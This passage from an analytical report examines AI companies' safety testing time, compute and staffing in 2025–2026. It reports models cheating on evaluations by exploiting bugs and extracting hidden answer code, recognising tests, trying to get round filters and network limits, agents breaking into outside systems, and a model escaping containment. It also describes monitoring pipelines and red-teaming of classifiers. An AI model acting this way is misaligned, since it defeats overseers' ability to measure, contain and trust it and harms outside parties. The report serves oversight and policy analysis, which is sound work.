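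Anthropic could therefore have replaced the open-ended promise with a limited one, such as holding a model for up to two months if its safeguards were late. That would meet Karnofsky's standard of ambitious but achievable. Two months would not be enough for safeguards that take years, and the rule would be difficult to write because it would have to define "late". A company might also treat the two months as a maximum and release the model on the last day, even if the safeguards weren't ready. But staff would know in advance that they had the extra time.

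A short delay may cost companies less money than they fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors who accept a six-week delay might react very differently to a two-year one. Six weeks is only about a seventh of the time that the sixfold buffer of 2023 would have lasted at the normal pace.

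## Time and capacity for testing models before release

A delay of a few weeks helps most if testers can finish important work in that time. Some tests run overnight, while others take specialists weeks. Companies rarely publish how long their testers had with a model, so many of the available figures come from the testers.

### From a near-final model to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) says that staff save several versions of the model, called snapshots, during training. They test a number of these, then judge the release candidate on its own abilities and on the trend leading up to it. Much of the testing can therefore start before training ends.

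| Step | What it needs | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Machines and a working snapshot | During training, then again on the final version |
| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards | Specialists who are free | Alongside the automated tests |
| Outside testing | Remote access, and free staff at another organisation | Alongside both |
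| Written judgement | The main results | After the tests, though staff can draft parts earlier |
| Release decision | The written judgement | Last |

In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had to wait for test results on o3 and o4-mini before it could determine that neither model reached the High threshold in any category.

Automated tests vary in length. In one biology test, Opus 5 had two hours to design RNA sequences. In another, it had up to 24 hours to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic ran each test eight times. With enough machines, staff can do all eight runs at once, but the second test could still take a full day.

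Suppose the automated tests take two working days, red-teaming and outside testing ten each, the written judgement three, and the decision one. The steps take 26 working days one after another, or 14 if the first three run at the same time. Now suppose that at the end of day 8 a tester finds a serious flaw, and staff need three days to retrain the model. If they repeat every step on the new version, the decision comes on day 25. If they repeat only the automated tests and rely on the red-teaming and outside testing of the old version, it comes on day 17. Repeating the human testing on the version customers will use therefore adds eight days.

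Anthropic saved some of that time on Opus 5 by having outsiders test earlier snapshots of the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of early snapshots, and outside firms attacked the safeguards of an earlier snapshot. Anthropic was confident that the safeguard results applied to the final model because its safeguards generally work the same way on every snapshot. That argument is stronger for filters around the model than for the model's own abilities, which further training can change.

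### How long testers have had

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days for their evaluations. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the newspaper's report to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. It quotes a current tester who thought the company should be more cautious, not less.

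When the publication Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. The framework covers what staff must test and who judges the results, so the reply left open whether the testers had enough time.

METR gives more exact figures. In February 2025, METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. That August, METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. On 1 September 2026, METR (2026) reported ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, METR (2026) reported the same for Claude Opus 5.5.

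| Date | Model | Testers | Reported time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI's evaluators | Six months | Press (City AM) |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | One week before release | Tester (METR) |
| April 2025 | Recent OpenAI models | Staff and outside groups | Days, sometimes under a week | People familiar with the matter (City AM) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Four weeks before release | Tester (METR) |
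| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours of work | Company (Anthropic) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 10a Labs | About 16 hours of work | Company (Anthropic) |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | Ten business days | Tester (METR) |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Ten business days | Tester (METR) |

These figures measure different things. An access date doesn't show how many people tested the model, and 100 hours could be two and a half weeks for one full-time tester or little more than a day for ten. The figures also don't show a steady decline. Four months after the Financial Times story, OpenAI gave METR four times as long with GPT-5 as it had with GPT-4.5. The six months for GPT-4 may partly reflect how unfamiliar such models were at the time.

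Companies also acknowledge that testing time is limited, but usually don't say how many days they had. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic warns that "time-limited evaluations" of biological risk may miss the danger from a model that makes biological research more productive in general. The UK AI Security Institute capped each attempt in its hacking tests at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It thought a higher limit would probably have improved the results, so the score may understate the model's ability.

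Anthropic warned in its roadmap that using interpretability methods on new frontier models was "at risk of taking longer than initial release dates". By October 2026, all its recent system cards included some interpretability evidence. Either the work went faster than the company had feared, or researchers did as much as they could before each release.

### Why the work is getting longer

Tests can become too easy as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. It couldn't find one, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. Anthropic dropped a hacking test called CyberGym from the Opus 5 system card because models had become too good at it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities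 are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If staff start writing a harder test only when a model beats the old one, they have to write it in the weeks before release.

Some models also cheat. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model exploited bugs in the tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated such cases:

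| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Another week of the same tests would probably not have helped much, because METR needed tasks on which the model couldn't cheat. Based on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

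METR also saw the model reasoning about its test environment. If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Testers then need more realistic scenarios, which take longer to build, or the company's records of how the model behaves in real work. METR worries that future models may become better at evading monitoring, and thinks nobody can rule this out in a traditional pre-release evaluation because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

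### How companies save time

Developers can save time by carrying over results from a stronger model. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more dangerous than Mythos 5 in biology and chemistry, so it ran only automated tests in those fields. It skipped expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

This saves scarce specialists for the models that need them most, but it works only if the company has ranked the models correctly. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic ranked it lower partly because of how it handled longer work. In one small experiment, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5, which kept getting stuck checking its own work, delivered 17 unranked designs on its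 first try and nothing on its second.

The experiment was weak evidence for skipping tests that might have taken specialists weeks, because it consisted of three runs and a later snapshot or better instructions might have stopped the excessive checking. Anthropic may well have been right about Opus 5 anyway. The experiment also shows that a day-long test can reveal a difference that short tests miss. Here the longer test made the new model look safer, but the next one could make a model look less safe.

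Outside testers save time by relying on information from the company. For Mythos 5.1, METR ran only a few tests of its own. Its main evidence included Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR could not have run 212 benchmarks itself in the ten business days it had, but relying on Anthropic's scores gave it little chance to catch an error in them.

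A company can also release a model with stricter safeguards while it finishes tuning them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes keeping a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get past the filters while staff work on reducing false alarms. This margin is a real buffer, but it inconveniences customers when the filters block harmless requests, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to finish the tuning.

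### Using a model internally before the audit

Companies often start using a model themselves before they release it. Under the alignment goal that Anthropic retired in October, the company had to audit a significantly more capable model before releasing it publicly, but could usually start temporary internal use before completing the audit. Staff then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval "within a reasonable period of time", which Anthropic did not define in days. The rule covered models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company, where a late audit could matter most.

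A good argument for some early use is that rare problems may not show up in an audit. While staff used Opus 5 internally, Anthropic caught it trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If a behaviour appears at random in one output in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A good audit needs fewer because testers design its scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, but they can't design scenarios for problems they haven't imagined.

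The argument depends on the safeguards being switched on. Alan Chan of GovAI, quoted in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that some internal safeguards were not in use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without some of their usual safeguards during tests in which the models broke into other companies' systems. Testing can be dangerous, so an extra month of it adds safety only if the test environment is secure.

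Chan also suspected that the tests companies publish before a release do not represent how those companies use their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published a week before he spoke, describes broader and more realistic alignment testing, with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. These additions make sense, but each one adds work to complete before the release date.

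### What happens to the time that automation saves

Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, the roadmap goal that staff finished twelve weeks early, has produced the most striking gain in speed. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, the company ran bug bounties that rewarded outsiders for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers, the AI filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic then ran the system on eight questions from the bounties against three generations of classifiers. Across the 24 question-classifier pairs, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

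Anthropic ran and graded this comparison itself, and as of October had not published the details. The original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison covered only biological ones. The figure of weeks to months is how long the bounties lasted, which could be much longer than anyone spent working on them. Still, winning 23 of 24 pairs is a large margin.

Human testers did better than automated attackers in the July tests of Opus 5's safeguards against hacking. In roughly 100 hours of testing, Trajectory Labs got the model to complete one of the forbidden tasks, though Anthropic doesn't expect the method to work widely. Automated attackers run by 10a Labs and Gray Swan didn't get it to complete any. These results don't contradict Anthropic's later comparison, which involved different attackers and safeguards, but they are a reason to keep some human testers.

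It's unclear whether the time saved will become a buffer or lead to earlier releases. The bounties tested classifiers that Anthropic was already using, so they probably weren't delaying any release. The first benefit is likely to be earlier warning, because staff can look for a weakness in the two days before a release instead of waiting for outsiders to find it months later. Faster testing also helps because the classifiers change often. Anthropic went through three generations during the five months of bounties, so a months-long bounty might finish after the company had replaced the classifier being tested.

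When testing holds up a release, finishing the tests sooner creates a buffer only if managers keep the original release date. An outsider could check this by comparing the date when testing ended with the release date, but companies rarely publish both. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a partial exception. METR (2026) completed its observations on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November, the same day as the model's system card. However, METR had tested an early snapshot, so Anthropic may have spent much of that time on further training rather than keeping it as a buffer, and METR's results wouldn't cover any problems that the training introduced.

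### The capacity of outside testers and auditors

Outside organisations also run short of staff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity may force the nonprofit to measure a model some time after release or skip it. In September 2026, METR published findings on Mythos 5.1 on the 1st and Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, and completed its observations on Mythos 5.2 on the 23rd. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also lists a broader risk assessment that ran from August to October. With a schedule this crowded, one difficult model could have delayed the rest.

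METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. Refusing payment helps protect its independence, but also means a company in a hurry can't pay METR to hire more testers.

Giving outside evaluators more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw much more internal information than it does in a pre-release test. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

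Government testers have had similar problems. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company, writes that its first team had neither the money nor the access to work inside the leading AI companies. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Taylor compares AI testing to checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when it's too late to fix the step that went wrong. He wants evaluators to work alongside developers throughout development. He contrasts this with a proposal from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for an industry-funded body that would test models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days would be about twice as long as METR had with the September models, but testing would still come at the end of development.

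Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and its roadmap has a goal on this for 15 December. Embedded evaluators could start testing early snapshots and already know the company's systems when the final model is ready. But they would be harder to share between companies, so this approach could require more evaluators overall.

Demand for outside auditors is about to grow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who can't start for months. If all six companies approach the same few qualified organisations in December, those organisations will also receive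 the work all at once.

Each company has also committed to having minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month to learn how the company works, examine controls whose standards may still be changing, and report to that meeting. Some committees will probably have to judge compliance before their auditor has any findings.

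## Computing power and staff assigned to safety

Outside auditors can only examine the safety work that a company's staff have done with the computing power their managers gave them. Companies seldom say how much that is. The best-known promise is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, from July 2023, which committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning AI much smarter than people.

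### What the 20% pledge meant

The words "secured to date" tie the amount to what OpenAI had in July 2023. Because AI companies add machines quickly, a fixed amount soon becomes a small share. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 would have been about 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three.

OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem, not only to its new Superalignment team, and expected many other teams to contribute. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, but the pledge, read literally, runs until July 2027.

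Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received close to 20%. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing before closing it and still have been on schedule.

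Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team published research in December 2023, but according to one source, the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. These accounts are good evidence that the team was short of computing power, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the exact wording of its promise, since other teams may have spent computing power on the same problem. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In their public reply to Leike, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote about testing models more rigorously during development, but did not offer a new share of computing power.

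The same sources said that OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and that researchers could request "flex" compute for new projects between budgets. Executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Most of the sources said that access became harder after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence, though one thought it had been hard from the start. OpenAI had spare capacity and a procedure for requesting it, but the safety team had no right to any of it. When executives decide each request separately, a team needs somebody powerful to argue for it, as Sutskever had done for Superalignment.

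### What companies disclose now

No AI company appears to publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing has a rough breakdown of its total computing spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Alignment research and safety tests presumably fall under research and development, along with the training of new products, so Anthropic could halve or double its computing for safety without visibly changing these figures.

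The most specific number is still OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, its most dangerous model at the time, OpenAI requires it whenever the model uses tools.

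The 20% for monitoring has little to do with the 20% of 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing it monitors. If monitored inference takes up a tenth of the company's machines, monitoring takes up another 2%. Even if OpenAI only ran monitored models, monitoring would use only a sixth of the total. OpenAI also said that the extra computing comes from internal research and that customers won't pay for it. A research team with the same allocation of machines can therefore run about a sixth less inference than before.

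Computing power used for monitoring can't serve as a reserve, because diverting it would leave models unwatched, and an emergency is likely to increase the need for monitoring. Suppose, for illustration, that the simple detectors account for 5 of the 20 percentage points of overhead and the investigators for the other 15. If the number of suspicious events triples, the investigators' share rises to 45 points and the total overhead to 50%, and OpenAI has to find the extra computing power elsewhere.

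A company could free computing power by stopping some of the monitored research. Monitoring usually adds about 20% to the machines a job needs, so stopping a job that uses 100 machines frees about 120. If somebody is willing to interrupt the research, it is therefore closer to a reserve than the monitoring is.

### Whether companies keep spare machines

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that it had few idle machines. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. The newsletter article *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites the filing as putting spending on the short-term contracts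 at $5.0 billion, about half of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending that quarter.

Anthropic says it buys short-term capacity in periods of high demand. This suggests it doesn't have plenty of suitable idle machines at those times, since it would use those first. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter alone, which made demand hard to predict, so the shortage may partly reflect a forecast that was too low.

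But Anthropic had also chosen to risk running short of computing power. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. He had signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Anthropic has to pay for its computing contracts even if its customers leave. A large reserve of idle machines would add to that financial risk.

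But companies can have reserve capacity without idle machines. Anthropic scheduled training around its customers' busiest hours, according to a source who spoke to Axios. That training could presumably also wait for an urgent safety test. Most of the company's computing power went to research and development in the first half of the year, so the potential reserve is very large. Anthropic has not said who may interrupt this work for safety, or how quickly. Without a rule on this, researchers will tend to use whatever machines become free, as OpenAI's did in August when restrictions on Astra freed some.

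Money is another possible reserve. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September. It had just spent $5 billion, about 3% of that amount, on short-term computing, which showed that it could buy that much capacity within three months. But it also had $69.8 billion in payments due on computing and infrastructure contracts over the following year, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Future revenue will cover much of that if the business keeps growing.

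A company also cannot always get machines when it needs them, even if it has the money. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its main suppliers, which are also its competitors, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic also rents machines from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors notes that either side can end those deals on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027. Other suppliers rely on borrowed money to build the capacity Anthropic has ordered, so that capacity may arrive late or not at all.

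An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks having several suppliers gives Anthropic "more room for error" than a smaller company has, though he distinguishes between capacity under contract and capacity that has electricity. Anthropic has also written software that assigns work to different types of chip across its suppliers, so an urgent safety test may be able to run on whichever suitable machines are free.

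Anthropic is also building cheaper, longer-term slack. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it secures data-centre space early and waits to commit to chips until it knows what it needs. Empty space costs less than idle chips and lets the company expand faster if demand is higher than expected, but it doesn't help with a safety test that has to finish within two weeks.

### Counting the people

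Companies disclose even less about safety staff. None appears to publish a regular count, so most available figures come from journalists and describe a single moment.

| Date | Company | What happened | Number of people | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Superalignment closed and its remaining staff moved to other teams | About 25 | Press report, no counting method given (Kahn) |
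| Months before May 2024 | OpenAI | Safety researchers left, besides the team's two leaders | At least six, from different teams | Press count (Kahn) |
| By August 2026 | OpenAI | The head of ethics and several senior alignment staff left | No total | Press report citing Axios (The Next Web) |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Resources moved from the secure research environment to broader hardening | Not given | Company's own log (Anthropic) |

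These figures can't be used to calculate a turnover rate, because the six researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 came from several teams, while the figure of 25 covers only Superalignment. The closure of that team also doesn't mean that the company lost 25 safety researchers, since some may have continued similar work elsewhere in the company. Any count also depends on who qualifies as safety staff. An engineer who makes a safety filter cheap enough to run may do as much for safety as an alignment researcher, but a count of the alignment team would leave the engineer out.

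The 2026 departures are hard to interpret for the same reason. If OpenAI hired more alignment researchers than it lost, its total capacity may have grown. But new staff need time to learn the company's systems, and they can't immediately replace a senior person who knows why an old test gave a misleading result.

A few departures can overload a small team. Suppose five interchangeable specialists are busy 80% of the time. If one leaves, the same work takes up all of the other four's time, and because jobs arrive at random, their backlog keeps growing. In a team of 25 that is also busy 80% of the time, one departure raises that figure only to 83%. Outsiders would therefore learn more if companies published the size and vacancies of each specialist team than if they published only a company-wide total.

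Moving staff between safety projects does not change the total, so even an exact count of safety staff would not have revealed Anthropic's decision in May to postpone its secure research environment. Outsiders could detect that kind of shortage only if they also knew which work had stopped.

### Whether AI agents supply the missing staff

AI agents now give AI companies a source of labour that can grow much faster than their workforce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code and running an experiment with it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

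The number measures how long agents run, including time spent on dead ends. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates it as 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, spread over several agents working at once. The figure covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for safety. For these reasons, it doesn't show that a safety team of ten now does the work of 41.

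METR (2026) cautioned in July that AI's contribution to research is difficult to compare with human effort, and that reports tend to favour successes. OpenAI's finding that people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks leaves out failed tasks, which also took staff time, and tasks whose outcome was uncertain. However, an intervention might be one sentence of advice that saves a researcher most of a day. Frequent interventions are compatible with a large gain in productivity, but they require somebody who understands the task to be available.

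AI agents have already freed up some specialists' time at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions to work on improving its systems. If the team can postpone those improvements when something urgent comes up, the freed time is reserve capacity, much like the project time of Google's reliability engineers.

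Extra labour can also create more work. In OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, the company's finance chief cites the 3.1 figure under the heading "More work becomes worth doing". Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. More experiments can produce more models, and more changes to existing ones, for safety staff to check.

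The overall effect depends on whether the time saved by AI agents grows faster than the amount of work to be checked. Suppose a testing team is at 95% utilisation and agents cut the human time each job needs by 60%. Utilisation falls to 38%, which leaves plenty of room for surprises. If the same technology lets researchers produce two and a half times as much work that needs checking, utilisation returns to 95%. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports a similar warning to Anthropic's investors: the company expected AI to speed up its progress dramatically soon, and safety, alignment and evaluation might not keep up.

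Agents help safety teams most when a result is easy to check. An attempt to get past a filter either works or fails, which is probably one reason Anthropic's automated attackers could do in a day or two what had taken its bug bounties weeks or months. It's much harder to check whether a model behaves well because it is safe or because it has recognised a test. An agent can collect evidence, but one built on the model being tested may share its blind spots, so its opinion is worth less than an independent expert's.

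People still make the final decisions. OpenAI says that its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote. A safety team that runs ten times as many tests may still have to wait for the same few people to decide whether the results justify a release. Those people will have more results to read, though agents can help by summarising them.

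The cost of running the agents is unlikely to be the main limit. In August, the median user in OpenAI's research organisation used over $600 of inference a day at customer prices, while someone at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Raising a 25-person safety team's use from the median to the 90th percentile would cost about $160,000 a day. Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Any large experiments the agents ran would cost extra, but even a company short of machines could run many more agents for its safety staff. It would have more trouble finding people to direct them and judge their work.

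The agents also need supervision. Fortune (2026) reported that, shortly before OpenAI published the 3.1 figure, evidence emerged that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page. Staff who suspect that a model is behaving dangerously may have to restrict its use, even by colleagues who rely on it to investigate. A safety plan that counts agents as reserve capacity therefore needs a second, trusted model or enough people to do the work without the first.

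## How companies found capacity during the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI needed machines and trusted staff for unscheduled work after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised part of its own research infrastructure. This incident and others at several companies that summer tested how much spare capacity the safety plans had.

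Before the much larger stops that began on 20 July, OpenAI had already paused use of a model over a smaller problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access to it and used the failures to design new tests. This probably caused little disruption, because the company had not yet come to rely on the model.

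### What OpenAI stopped

| Start | What stopped | What continued | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | A shared service used for training | Jobs that didn't run code or use internet tools | Fairly quickly, with new restrictions |
| July | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Tests of new safeguards and some other research | After two weeks |
| 7 August | Astra jobs that didn't meet new security rules | Astra jobs that did, and work on other models | Job by job; some small runs were still on hold on 1 September |
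| By 18 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Smaller training runs and tests | 28 August |
| 20 September | One training run, and later all training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | Presumably work on less capable models | 1 October |

After the July shutdown, reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their jobs to fit the new restrictions. Astra's experiments didn't stop completely, but OpenAI says that most of the computing power they used between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. Staff dropped their ordinary experiments and used that part of Astra's allocation as reserve capacity for repairs, though OpenAI's framework had not set it aside for this purpose.

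The August restrictions followed a few days of tests on Astra, which led OpenAI to conclude on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day and said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI applied its framework's rule on safeguards during development while the finding was still uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

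OpenAI doesn't say when it first put its largest run on hold. If the hold began with the July shutdown, it lasted 39 days. During the hold, staff used smaller runs to check the new safeguards and look for more evidence that the models would behave as intended.

It is also unclear how long the restrictions delayed Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had told the administration it planned a delay, but OpenAI gave no original release date. According to Fortune, the release began a few days before 8 September, about four weeks after the August finding. On 1 September, OpenAI was still running a new round of red-teaming. It planned to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers at first, and expected its safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately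 wanted. These restrictions let OpenAI release Astra before staff had finished tuning the safeguards.

OpenAI had argued that its controls would handle the problem that arose in September. Its safety case, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to stop the run by hand.

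Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, counting from the incident. Most of the affected work may have stopped for less time, because OpenAI first stopped a single run and decided on the wider pause afterwards. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company announced the wider pause on 25 September. If it took effect that day, it lasted six days.

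### Costs without figures

OpenAI has not published how much money any of these stops cost or how many staff changed jobs. On 18 August, it wrote only that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later post in which the company also said that pausing was a competitive disadvantage.

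OpenAI lost roughly 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October, or about a third, to the two-week pause and the 11 days in September. The largest run could have lost 50 days, or about two thirds, if it was on hold from 20 July. OpenAI also lost some completed work, because it will not resume training the model involved in the September incident. It plans a fresh run with improvements to the model's alignment, and has not said how much computing power went into the old one.

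Researchers seem to have supplied much of the extra labour themselves by adapting their own jobs to the new environments. Many were available because they couldn't continue their usual experiments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the secure environments before other jobs, so at least some safety researchers had been waiting too. An environment that already met the stricter rules would have let their work continue.

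### Where Astra's machines went

OpenAI published unusually detailed figures for the week after 7 August, though they cover only a selection of its reinforcement learning jobs. The number of graphics processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI doesn't give Astra's share of the total, but readers can calculate it. Let *A* be that share before the restrictions, so that other models had 1 − *A*. Then

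0.172 × (1 − *A*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*,

which gives *A* ≈ 0.255. For every 100 processors in use beforehand, the change looks like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

Total use therefore fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect when processors are scarce. If many suitable processors had already been idle, researchers would have had less reason to wait for Astra's. The remaining 2% may have been idle after the change, or may have been used for work the figures don't cover.

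Some of the rise might have happened anyway. Teams were still recovering from the July shutdown, and experiments per active researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers moving to other models, though some of them reported doing so. The sample is also small, covering one week at one company.

The July shutdown had a different effect because it removed a service that many kinds of training shared. The total amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply, and researchers couldn't simply switch to another model. A company can probably restrict one model without leaving many machines unused, but a flaw in shared infrastructure can stop much of its research at once. If that happens, spare environments would be more useful than spare machines.

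How much the August restrictions slowed research depends on what the other experiments were worth. If an hour of processor time was equally useful with any model, research slowed by about 2%. If an hour with Astra was worth twice as much as an hour with another model, it slowed by about 14%. If only Astra experiments mattered, it slowed by 59%. The true figure is probably well below 59%, because researchers can try out many ideas on a weaker model and use the results on a stronger one. But the experiments that filled the gap were presumably ones researchers had considered less urgent the week before.

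The restrictions may also have reduced safety work on Astra. Safety and security tests took up more than half of Astra's allocation between 20 July and 6 August. If that was still true just before the restrictions, stopping every other Astra job would have cut the allocation by less than 50%. It fell by 59.2%, so in that case some of the tests must have stopped too, possibly because they were complete.

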